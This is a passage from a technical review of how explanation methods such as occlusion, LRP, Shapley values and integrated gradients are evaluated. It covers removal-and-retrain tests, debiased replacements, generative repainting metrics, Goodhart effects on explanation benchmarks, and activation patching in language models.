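Neither area can be below 0 or above 1, so the first improvement cannot exceed R and the second cannot exceed 1 − R. A good explanation cannot ruin the prediction much faster than random removal if random removal already ruins it quickly, or preserve it much longer if random removal hardly changes it. The experiments were consistent with this. As R rose, the gaps between methods widened when the most influential regions were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and narrowed when the least influential were removed first (−0.92).

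Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two improvements together. R cancels, which leaves the symmetric measure:

A_least − A_most

For example, if R is 0.3, A_most is 0.1 and A_least is 0.6, the improvements are 0.2 and 0.3, and the symmetric measure is 0.5. A random order scores zero regardless of the replacement value.

With this measure, the 40 versions produced only 7 rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between methods next to each other in the lower places. LRP's score also varied much less across the versions, with a variance of 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two one-sided improvements. This makes results from different studies easier to compare, though 40 versions that agree could still share a fault. Apart from the random order, the rankings included only gradient and propagation methods, so the drop from 17 and 23 rankings to 7 does not show how stable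 occlusion's place would be.

### Matched and mismatched replacements

Blücher and colleagues included the removal-based explanations in a final comparison. They divided each image into only 25 regions, because Shapley values take too long to estimate with more, and used the older ResNet-50. They filled the removed regions by classical inpainting in the symmetric test and with the diffusion model in a second, one-sided test, where they removed the most influential regions first.

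| Explanation | Symmetric measure, inpainting | One-sided improvement, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, best replacement | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, worst replacement | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Single-region occlusion | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Absolute gradient, averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| One region added to an empty image | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |

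In the symmetric test, Shapley values scored best when they were computed with the test's own inpainting and worst with the average colour. Matching the explanation's replacement to the test's therefore raised the score by 0.07 over the average colour. Blücher and colleagues checked this with four replacements in the test and both kinds of measure. Matched Shapley values scored best in six of these eight cases, and were less than 0.002 behind the best in the other two. The symmetric measure does not remove this bias. A mismatch worsened the symmetric score by up to 0.072, compared with 0.015 for the one-sided score, although symmetric scores are also larger overall.

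Even with the worst replacement, however, Shapley values scored 0.40 in the symmetric test, ahead of LRP, so their lead cannot come from the replacement alone. The test's procedure may also contribute to it, because Shapley values, like the test, measure each region while many others are missing. Shapley values did not always lead in the diffusion test, where no explanation had a matching replacement. LRP scored 0.21 there, between the best and worst Shapley values.

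Plain occlusion did not beat LRP in either test. In the symmetric test, it scored 0.33 to LRP's 0.35, even though it used the same inpainting as the test. A gap of 0.02 in a single set-up is too small to show that LRP is clearly better, but matching the test's replacement was evidently not enough for occlusion to win. Blücher and colleagues conclude that explanations based on occlusion are significantly more faithful than those computed pixel by pixel. Their figures support this for Shapley values but not for single-region occlusion.

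### Retraining the network after removal

The symmetric measure leaves the altered images as strange to the network as before. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, had already tried to make them familiar. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training image and every test image.
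2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the heatmaps.

Hooker and colleagues tested how much difference retraining makes when pixels are removed at random. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced 90% of the pixels. Networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had survived, and the original network had failed because it had never seen images altered in this way.

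Hooker and colleagues showed how replacement values can distort a removal test, using artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried any information. They deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the worst possible ranking looked fairly good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features, or 75% of the total.

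On photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to work in the ordinary test. Under ROAR, removing the pixels they ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels did, and often less. The only methods that did far better than chance combined the gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image, either by averaging their squares or by taking their variance. Hooker and colleagues did not test occlusion or LRP.

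ROAR's main weakness is that the retrained network is not the one that produced the heatmaps. Suppose a network recognises cars by a white square in the corner, and a heatmap correctly marks the square. When the square is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the cars themselves. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct heatmap gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide an effect until all of them are removed. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original model. That is reasonable, but it means a good ROAR score is more informative than a bad one.

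The test also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Testing occlusion would also require making a map for every training image, and ImageNet has almost 1.3 million of them.

### Hiding which pixels were removed

The white square points to another flaw. If the heatmap marks the corner of every picture of a car, ROAR leaves a grey patch there, and the retrained network can then recognise cars by the patch.

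Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the pattern of removed pixels reveals about an image's class. They trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white images showing which pixels a heatmap had ranked highest. The original images were small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. With masks from one variant of integrated gradients, the network named the right class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

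They describe the problem with mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reveals about b. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, I(x′; C | M) is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure, and I(C; M) is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term can cancel I(C; M), but only if the altered image does not reveal the mask. Grey replacement pixels are easy to spot, so with them the last term is close to zero and the mask's information is counted in full.

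To remedy this, Rong and colleagues use a replacement that is hard to notice. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12. Where the neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise exact averages. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), uses this replacement and skips the retraining.

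They ranked eight explanation methods under different versions of the test and calculated how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
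| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The new replacement made retraining almost unnecessary, which cut the time for one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The two removal orders still conflict somewhat, with an agreement of about 0.6. Rong and colleagues suggest that part of this conflict may be legitimate, since a method could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

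All eight methods were versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, whose maps tend to scatter relevance over many separate pixels. ROAD fills removed pixels by averaging their neighbours, which should hide scattered gaps well. An occlusion map ranks whole patches together, so removing the top-ranked pixels leaves larger gaps. Averaging would turn the middle of a large gap into a smooth blur that a network could probably recognise, so ROAD may be less effective for occlusion maps.

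#### A preference for blurred maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a fault that neither retraining nor the less revealing replacement had removed. They blurred heatmaps with one of two simple filters before testing them. The filters use only the heatmap, so they cannot add information about the network. Yet the two filters improved the score in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR, and in 76 and 78 under ROAD.

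This alone does not prove that the scores are wrong. A gradient map may contain a useful but noisy signal, and averaging neighbouring pixels can bring the right region to the top of the ranking without adding information. A comparison between two random maps is stronger evidence, because neither depends on the network. One map was of scattered pixels to remove, and the other was of a single rectangle with the same total area. The table shows the accuracy of retrained networks on photographs of 200 kinds of bird, where lower accuracy counts as better.

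| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A bird with half its pixels missing is still recognisable if the gaps are scattered, because the neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, whereas a rectangle can hide the whole bird. Across real explanation methods, the roughness of the maps alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

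Song and colleagues did not test occlusion either, but a removal test that follows an occlusion map made with large patches removes pixels in blocks. Such a map would probably have an advantage over a finely detailed LRP map, even if both were equally faithful. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's roughness next to its score. Blücher and colleagues took another precaution by averaging every map over the same regions before removing anything, so that all methods removed blocks of the same shape.

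### Painting in a rival class

A generator can also replace evidence with something specific. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, paint in evidence for the network's second choice and check whether that class takes over:

1. Find the network's two most probable classes for the image, for example "dog" and "cat".
2. Select the patches that the heatmap for "dog" ranks highest, from 10% to 50% of the image.
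3. Have Stable Diffusion, an image generator, repaint those patches with the instruction "cat".
4. Run the network on the result. If the answer is anything other than "cat", the score is zero.
5. If the answer is "cat", compute a new heatmap for "cat". The score is the share of its top-ranked pixels that lie in the repainted patches or in places that the "cat" heatmap for the original image had already marked.

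A common fault in older tests is that they count a change of answer from "dog" to "jigsaw puzzle" as a success, even if blank squares caused it. This test requires a particular answer, so it gives that change a score of zero.

Cohen and colleagues judged their test by how far it separates real explanations from random maps. They rescaled each test's results to run from 0 to 1, then computed the distance between the average explanation and the random one.

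| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Blurring | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Repainting as the second class | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Repainting separated them best on the three convolutional networks, while blurring was slightly better on the transformer. Repainting also changed the ranking on convolutional networks, from SmoothGrad first in the older tests to a result that favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had benefited from its scattered maps, because blanking out scattered pixels creates especially unnatural images.

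Cohen and colleagues' own test may have the opposite bias. They select patches because Stable Diffusion repaints connected areas better than isolated pixels, so a compact map may score well by giving the generator room to paint a cat. The generator can also change the model's prediction without removing the original evidence. They stop at 50% because beyond that the generator often adds another object, but a cat painted in an empty corner could have the same effect at 20%. The final weighting also relies on a second heatmap from the method being tested.

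Cohen and colleagues also showed 22 participants pairs of heatmaps for images on which the new test and an older one gave different methods the better score. Across 656 responses, the participants overwhelmingly chose the map that scored better on the new test. The researchers take this as evidence of both faithfulness and plausibility, but it supports only plausibility, since the participants had no way of knowing what the network had computed.

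Repainting is slow, works only for the network's top class, and requires a generator that can draw the second-ranked class. Cohen and colleagues could use 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG. They did not include occlusion, so its ranking is unknown.

### Controlling how much of a text is removed

The tests that Huang and Chan published in January 2026 give every explanation the same expected amount of removal, whatever the size of its relevances. A word's relevance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, serves as the probability of keeping or blanking it. Huang and Chan raise every relevance s to a power α and choose α so that the average probability equals a target π:

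(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

For example, two words with relevances of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. If the target average is 0.6, raising each relevance to the power α = ½ gives 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6, with the words still ranked in the same order.

The sufficiency test keeps the words of high relevance and blanks the others. Every method beat random relevances on this test on average over five datasets, but no method led clearly. Value Zeroing, which is related to occlusion, scored 0.495 on one language model and 0.463 on the other. DeepLIFT scored 0.505 and 0.460, and random relevances scored 0.427 and 0.365. On one set of film reviews, most methods beat random relevances only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the models need that much context or the explanations rank the most important words wrongly.

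The test still replaces blanked words with zeros inside the model, and some scores suggest that this causes problems. A comprehensiveness score of 1 means that the predictions changed as much as they would if every word were blank. For yes-or-no questions, DeepLIFT scored 2.23 on one model and random relevances scored 1.89, so blanking part of the text changed the predictions about twice as much as blanking all of it. The model may have happened to give an answer close to the original one when it had no text, which would make the scale misleading, or the gaps may have disrupted its predictions more than an empty input did. Controlling the number of blanks solves neither problem, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may still be unlike natural text.

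They also ran a version that keeps the model's attention weights at their original values, so blanks cannot redirect attention between the remaining words. This isolates the effect of the missing content, but the model no longer responds to the altered text as it normally would.

### How reliable the measures themselves are

Klotz and colleagues rated the measures themselves for consistency, using the procedure described earlier. The faithfulness measure that removes whole regions and tracks the fall in the output scored 0.60 out of 1.

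They then varied its settings on satellite images made up of ten bands of light, some of them invisible to people.

| Removed first | Replacement | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Least relevant regions | average value | 0.75 |
| Most relevant regions | average value | 0.64 |
| Most relevant regions | black | 0.61 |
| Most relevant regions | uniform random values | 0.58 |

Black represents missing data poorly in such images, because some bands are rarely zero. Yet changing the replacement value changed the reliability by only 0.06, while reversing the order of removal changed it by 0.11. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When farmland fills most of a picture, the network can recognise it from whatever is left, so removing the most relevant part has little effect at first. They did not test black or random values when removing the least relevant regions first, so the best combination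 is uncertain.

Klotz and colleagues' preference for that order is hard to reconcile with the results of Blücher and colleagues. If a network can recognise farmland from any remaining piece, its confidence should stay high when regions are removed at random. That means a high R, which according to Blücher and colleagues favours removing the most influential regions first. Both results could hold if even average values disturb a network trained on ten bands enough to make R low, but Klotz and colleagues did not measure R. They also rated consistency under noise, while Blücher and colleagues looked at how far a test separates the methods, and a setting that is good for one may not be good for the other.

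## What a score means when the explanation and the test use the same procedure

Occlusion always gets a perfect score on deletion rank correlation, because both measure the effect of deleting one word at a time. The score would be perfect for any text and any model, including a network with random weights, so it is no evidence that the map reflects what the model has learned.

The perfect score confirms that the map accurately reports the effects of single deletions, which was not in doubt. It doesn't show that those effects make a good explanation, and for redundant words like "dreadful" and "awful" they don't. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) makes the same objection to tests that work too much like the explanation, because they measure how similar the explanation is to the test and treat the test as ground truth.

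The objection weakens as the explanation and the test become less alike. Occlusion can do badly when a test deletes many words, and on Zhou and Shah's film reviews it scored slightly below integrated gradients, which deletes nothing. Because occlusion can do badly on such a test, its score carries some information. It is harder to know how much of a good score comes from the overlap between the procedures, although Blücher and colleagues measured part of this effect when they matched the replacement values.

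*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* goes further and argues that nobody should use removal tests to compare explanations. Its experiment compared three methods on film reviews. Occlusion and input marginalisation each did best when the test removed words the same way the method did, as Pham and colleagues also found. The third method, HEDGE, scores a phrase by replacing all the other words with a padding symbol. It came last in all four tests that changed the highest-ranked words, but first when the researchers padded the lowest-ranked words instead, with 0.978 to occlusion's 0.935.

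They conclude that the choice of test can make any of the three methods the winner. That is true, but the last test also measured a different property. HEDGE's relevances describe what a phrase can do without the rest of the sentence, and padding the unimportant words is a reasonable way to check that. We can't tell from a table of results whether a test is rigged or measures another property, so we have to argue about which property matters.

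### Turning tests into explanations

Zhou and Shah call the general form of this point the definition–evaluation duality. Any test that needs only the model and the input can be turned into an explanation method by searching for the explanation that scores best on it. Any explanation method can also be used as a test, which scores other explanations by how closely they match the method's own. For example, a method that ranked words alphabetically would win a test that measured distance from alphabetical order. That win would be worthless because nobody would accept the test, and a win on any other test is likewise only as meaningful as the reasons for using it.

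This is awkward for anyone who uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to show that LIME or SHAP is good. If those two scores define a good explanation, it would be simpler to search for the explanation with the best scores. Zhou and Shah consider two possible replies. The first is that the search might be too hard, since their sentences average 19 words, which can be ranked in more than 120 quadrillion ways. But the beam search described earlier beat every other method on both scores and took less time than LIME.

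The more serious reply is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. A ranking found by search might do well because of quirks in the two scores and be a poor explanation in other respects.

### When the overlap is harmless

The overlap between occlusion and a removal test is not a flaw if one wants to know the effect of removal. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its loan model would decide differently if an applicant left the postcode blank, and the model was trained on forms that include blank postcodes. Blanking the postcode and rerunning the model answers this exactly, so an explanation that disagrees with occlusion is wrong for this purpose. LRP would give the postcode a share of the score, which answers the question less directly, however well the propagation rules suit the network.

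Zhou and Shah also found little sign that their search had exploited the scores it optimised. Deleting its top-ranked word changed 25.0% of the predictions, close to the maximum that occlusion reached. Its deletion rank correlation, 0.438, was between SHAP's and LIME's. They then added random noise to each word's position in the rankings, with a standard deviation of up to four places. If the search had relied on a few lucky sequences of deletions, its comprehensiveness should have fallen sharply. Its comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than the other methods' but was still the highest.

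These are all removal tests, so success on them is weak evidence that the search found something more general. The planted words are a better check, and the search did about as well on them as LIME and SHAP overall. Optimising the scores therefore did no obvious harm, but despite its large lead in comprehensiveness, the search didn't generally find more of the planted words.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better explanation

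Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the scores without improving the explanations. They modified text classifiers but kept the predictions and explanations for ordinary texts essentially the same. The table shows the effect on comprehensiveness for film reviews.

| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
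| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

After the change, randomly chosen words scored higher than any real explanation had before it. Attention weights also overtook LIME. This is possible because comprehensiveness depends on how a model responds to texts with words missing, which can change while its response to complete texts stays the same.

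Hsia and colleagues changed the models, not the explanations, so their result doesn't show that a high score for occlusion on an ordinary model is meaningless. It casts more doubt on comparisons between models. One classifier's explanations may score higher than another's only because the two classifiers react differently to gaps in the input. Blücher and colleagues' two ResNet-50 networks differed in this way even though nobody had tried to influence the scores.

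Hsia and colleagues consider it reasonable to optimise for a benchmark if scoring well on it requires producing something of value. Researchers competed for years to lower the error rate on ImageNet, for example, and could do so only by making real advances in computer vision. But a method can score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency without producing anything of value.

#### An explainer trained on the test

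*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the deletion and insertion scores as a training objective. Its method, AHA, is a neural network that takes an image and produces a heatmap for a particular classifier. During training, the system removes and restores parts of the image in the order given by the heatmap, runs the classifier on the results, and adjusts AHA to improve the scores. Ordinary sorting would block this adjustment, because a small change in relevance usually leaves the order unchanged and occasionally swaps two regions. Training therefore uses an approximate sort in which each region can belong partly to several ranks.

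Schinagl and colleagues expected that an AHA trained on single pixels would learn to exploit weaknesses in the classifier. So they had it rank squares 8 to 32 pixels wide, varied the squares' size and position, and penalised isolated peaks in the map. In the comparison by Samek and colleagues, integrated gradients had run into the problem that Schinagl and colleagues wanted to avoid.

On ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, the gap between AHA's insertion and deletion scores was 0.473 (larger is better). Three extra optimisation steps on each test image raised it to 0.527. The best competitor, which removes sets of patches, scored 0.496 and took over a second per image, compared with 0.016 seconds for AHA without the extra steps. AHA was trained on this test and ought to do well on it, so these figures mainly show that the training worked.

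Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only stand-ins for the quality of an explanation, and they checked AHA on measures it had not been trained on. AHA had the best ROAD score of four methods, 0.555 against 0.543 for the next best, and it matched the outlines of objects well. But ROAD is another removal test, and the match with outlines may partly result from AHA's design. AHA is built on DINOv3, a general-purpose image model that could supply accurate outlines whether or not the classifier uses those objects.

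Schinagl and colleagues also took an AHA trained to explain a different transformer, ViT-B/32, and tested its maps on ViT-B/16, where they scored 0.650. MDA, an older method that searches for the best map for each image, scored only 0.624 even when it searched with ViT-B/16 itself. Schinagl and colleagues regard this as successful transfer, since networks that classify an image correctly tend to rely on similar parts of it. That is plausible, but it also means that a map can get a high removal score without using any information about the particular network it is supposed to explain.

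An experiment with a planted shortcut showed the difference. ViT-B/16 was retrained with a small white circle in every training picture of sunglasses, after which it recognised sunglasses with the circle 100% of the time. The original AHA, trained without the circle, marked the features that usually identify the class. Its map highlighted the circle only after a few steps of optimisation against the retrained network. This was a deliberately hard case, since AHA is meant to explain the network it was trained on. But the first map would have looked convincing to anyone who didn't know about the circle.

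### Tests that favour propagation methods

The same argument applies to tests that occlusion fails. One such test checks whether the relevances add up to the output. Methods that conserve relevance pass it by design, so the result is not evidence for those methods or against occlusion, which is not meant to divide the output into shares.

The check is still useful for finding calculation mistakes. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. The slope at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has almost flattened out. Integrated gradients computed from that one slope would assign x a relevance of 0.034, and comparing this with 0.993 would show that the calculation needed more steps. Passing the check means that integrated gradients were computed properly, but it is no reason to prefer the method to occlusion.

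Infidelity, the average squared error in predicting how the output changes, looks more neutral because no family of methods wins it automatically. But the best possible explanation follows from a formula as soon as someone decides how the test will change the input. If I is the list of amounts subtracted from the features, and E is the average over all the changes in the test, the optimum is

φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ · E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))]

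The earlier example of two redundant features shows how much depends on that decision. The output drops from 1 to 0 only when both features are removed. Occlusion's map is (0, 0), while Shapley values and LRP with the positive-only rule give (½, ½). The table shows each map's infidelity (lower is better).

| Changes in the test | Map (0, 0) | Map (½, ½) | Best possible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | 0 | 0.25 | (0, 0) |
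| Always remove both | 1 | 0 | any two values that add up to 1 |
| Each feature alone and both together, equally often | 0.33 | 0.17 | (⅓, ⅓), which scores 0.11 |

Occlusion has the best score in the first row, LRP has the best in the second, and neither map is the best in the third. Someone could therefore favor either method by choosing the test. All three tests use the same formula, so a paper that reported only "infidelity" would leave out the choice that decided the result.

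### A parallel inside language models

Researchers who study how language models work internally have a similar difficulty with activation patching, the direct method that RelP approximates. They run a model on two similar prompts, replace one component's activation in the first run with its value from the second, and record how the output changes. The standard method needs a separate run for each combination of component and example, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains, so 1,000 components and 100 examples take 100,000 runs. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), *attribution patching* estimates all the effects for a pair of prompts from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. RelP replaces the slope with a coefficient from LRP.

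*RelP* compared both shortcuts with activation patching, which it treated as the ground truth. It used 100 pairs of prompts. The first prompt in each pair was a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna", and the second swapped the two names. The output was the difference between the two names' logits. The table gives some of the shortcuts' correlations with activation patching. An MLP is a block of ordinary neurons between attention layers, and the residual stream is the running total that each layer adds to.

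| Model and component | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, attention | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large, MLPs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B, residual stream | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B, MLPs | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP's high scores are not circular in the way that occlusion's perfect score is. Activation patching would have a correlation of 1 with itself by definition, but RelP never replaces an activation, and its correlation of 0.956 with patching could have been as low as 0.006. This is good evidence that LRP can predict the effects of patching in GPT-2 Large, but the evidence is much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison.

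This makes RelP faithful only if patching one component at a time is the right standard. If two components can do the same job, patching either one may hardly change the output, and a method that correctly credited both would then score worse. The comparison of AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores by You and colleagues has the same weakness. One advantage of activation patching over a grey square is that the replacement comes from a real prompt, but a run that mixes activations from two prompts is still artificial.

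*RelP* also includes a test that is less close to single-component patching. The researchers used RelP to find the parts of a small model, Pythia-70M, that make verbs agree with their subjects. They kept only the highest-scoring parts, replaced the rest with average activations, and measured how much of the model's performance survived on 100 new sentences:

(performance with the selected parts − performance with none) / (performance of the full model − performance with none)

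RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps, and it took less computation. The comparison was in effect an insertion test for components. It kept or removed many of them together, so RelP could have done badly on it despite agreeing with single-component patching. But the comparison didn't include activation patching, so it can't be used to tell whether RelP is wrong when the two methods disagree.

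### What makes a test informative

In known-answer tests, the explanation method has no access to the answer, which is an advantage. Zhou and Shah compare this to testing classifiers, which never receive the correct labels for their test images. But researchers can only plant fairly simple evidence, and a method that finds a planted white circle may still miss a subtler fault.

The hidden answer also has to be about the model. Human annotations are hidden from explanation methods too, but they describe how people would solve the task. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* reports an experiment with a model trained on RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The model chose the right answer 65.7% of the time. When given only the passage and the possible answers, without the question, it still gave its original answer in 64.0% of cases. A faithful heatmap would often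 have given the question little relevance, and would have scored lower for it when compared with human annotations.

A test is also more informative if it works differently from the explanation. Occlusion found every planted single word in Zhou and Shah's experiment, which is better evidence for occlusion than its perfect rank correlation, because occlusion could have missed some of the words. Similarly, LRP's near-tie with occlusion on deleted words is better evidence for LRP than the fact that it conserves relevance.

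Using several criteria helps only if they differ enough. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) scored explanations on nine measures, including localisation and a comparison of maps for different classes, but five of the nine replace pixels with the average colour of the dataset. If that colour distorts a network's output, the distortion could affect all five scores, and an average over the nine would give that distortion more weight than any other property. Sarpong and Commey recommend using diverse measures and reporting where they disagree.

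The other approach is to measure whether an explanation helps anyone. Zhou and Shah call this demonstrable utility and argue that it would bypass the problem of explanations designed to score well on a test. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) proposes measuring it by having participants study a set of images with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then try to predict the model's output on other images. Usefulness is their accuracy divided by that of people who studied without heatmaps. If the two groups were right 75% and 60% of the time, for example, the usefulness would be 1.25.

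Removal scores have been a poor guide to such benefits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes a comparison in which faithfulness scores correlated negatively with usefulness on two datasets, one of huskies and wolves and one of leaves. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, gave people heatmaps to help them classify images with an AI system. The heatmaps were no more helpful than similar images from the training set. When classifying dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the AI system alone. Automatic scores for the heatmaps correlated poorly with how well people and the system performed together.

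These results don't prove that the automatic scores are wrong about faithfulness. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that researchers often confuse faithfulness with usefulness, and a faithful map may be useless because people can't interpret it. A map can also be useful without being faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights that improve people's decisions. One experiment could address both properties by planting a fault in a model and measuring how much sooner people find it with heatmaps than without. Neither the participants nor the explanation method would be given any information about the fault. Sarpong and Commey note that user studies are expensive and often too small to detect a difference.
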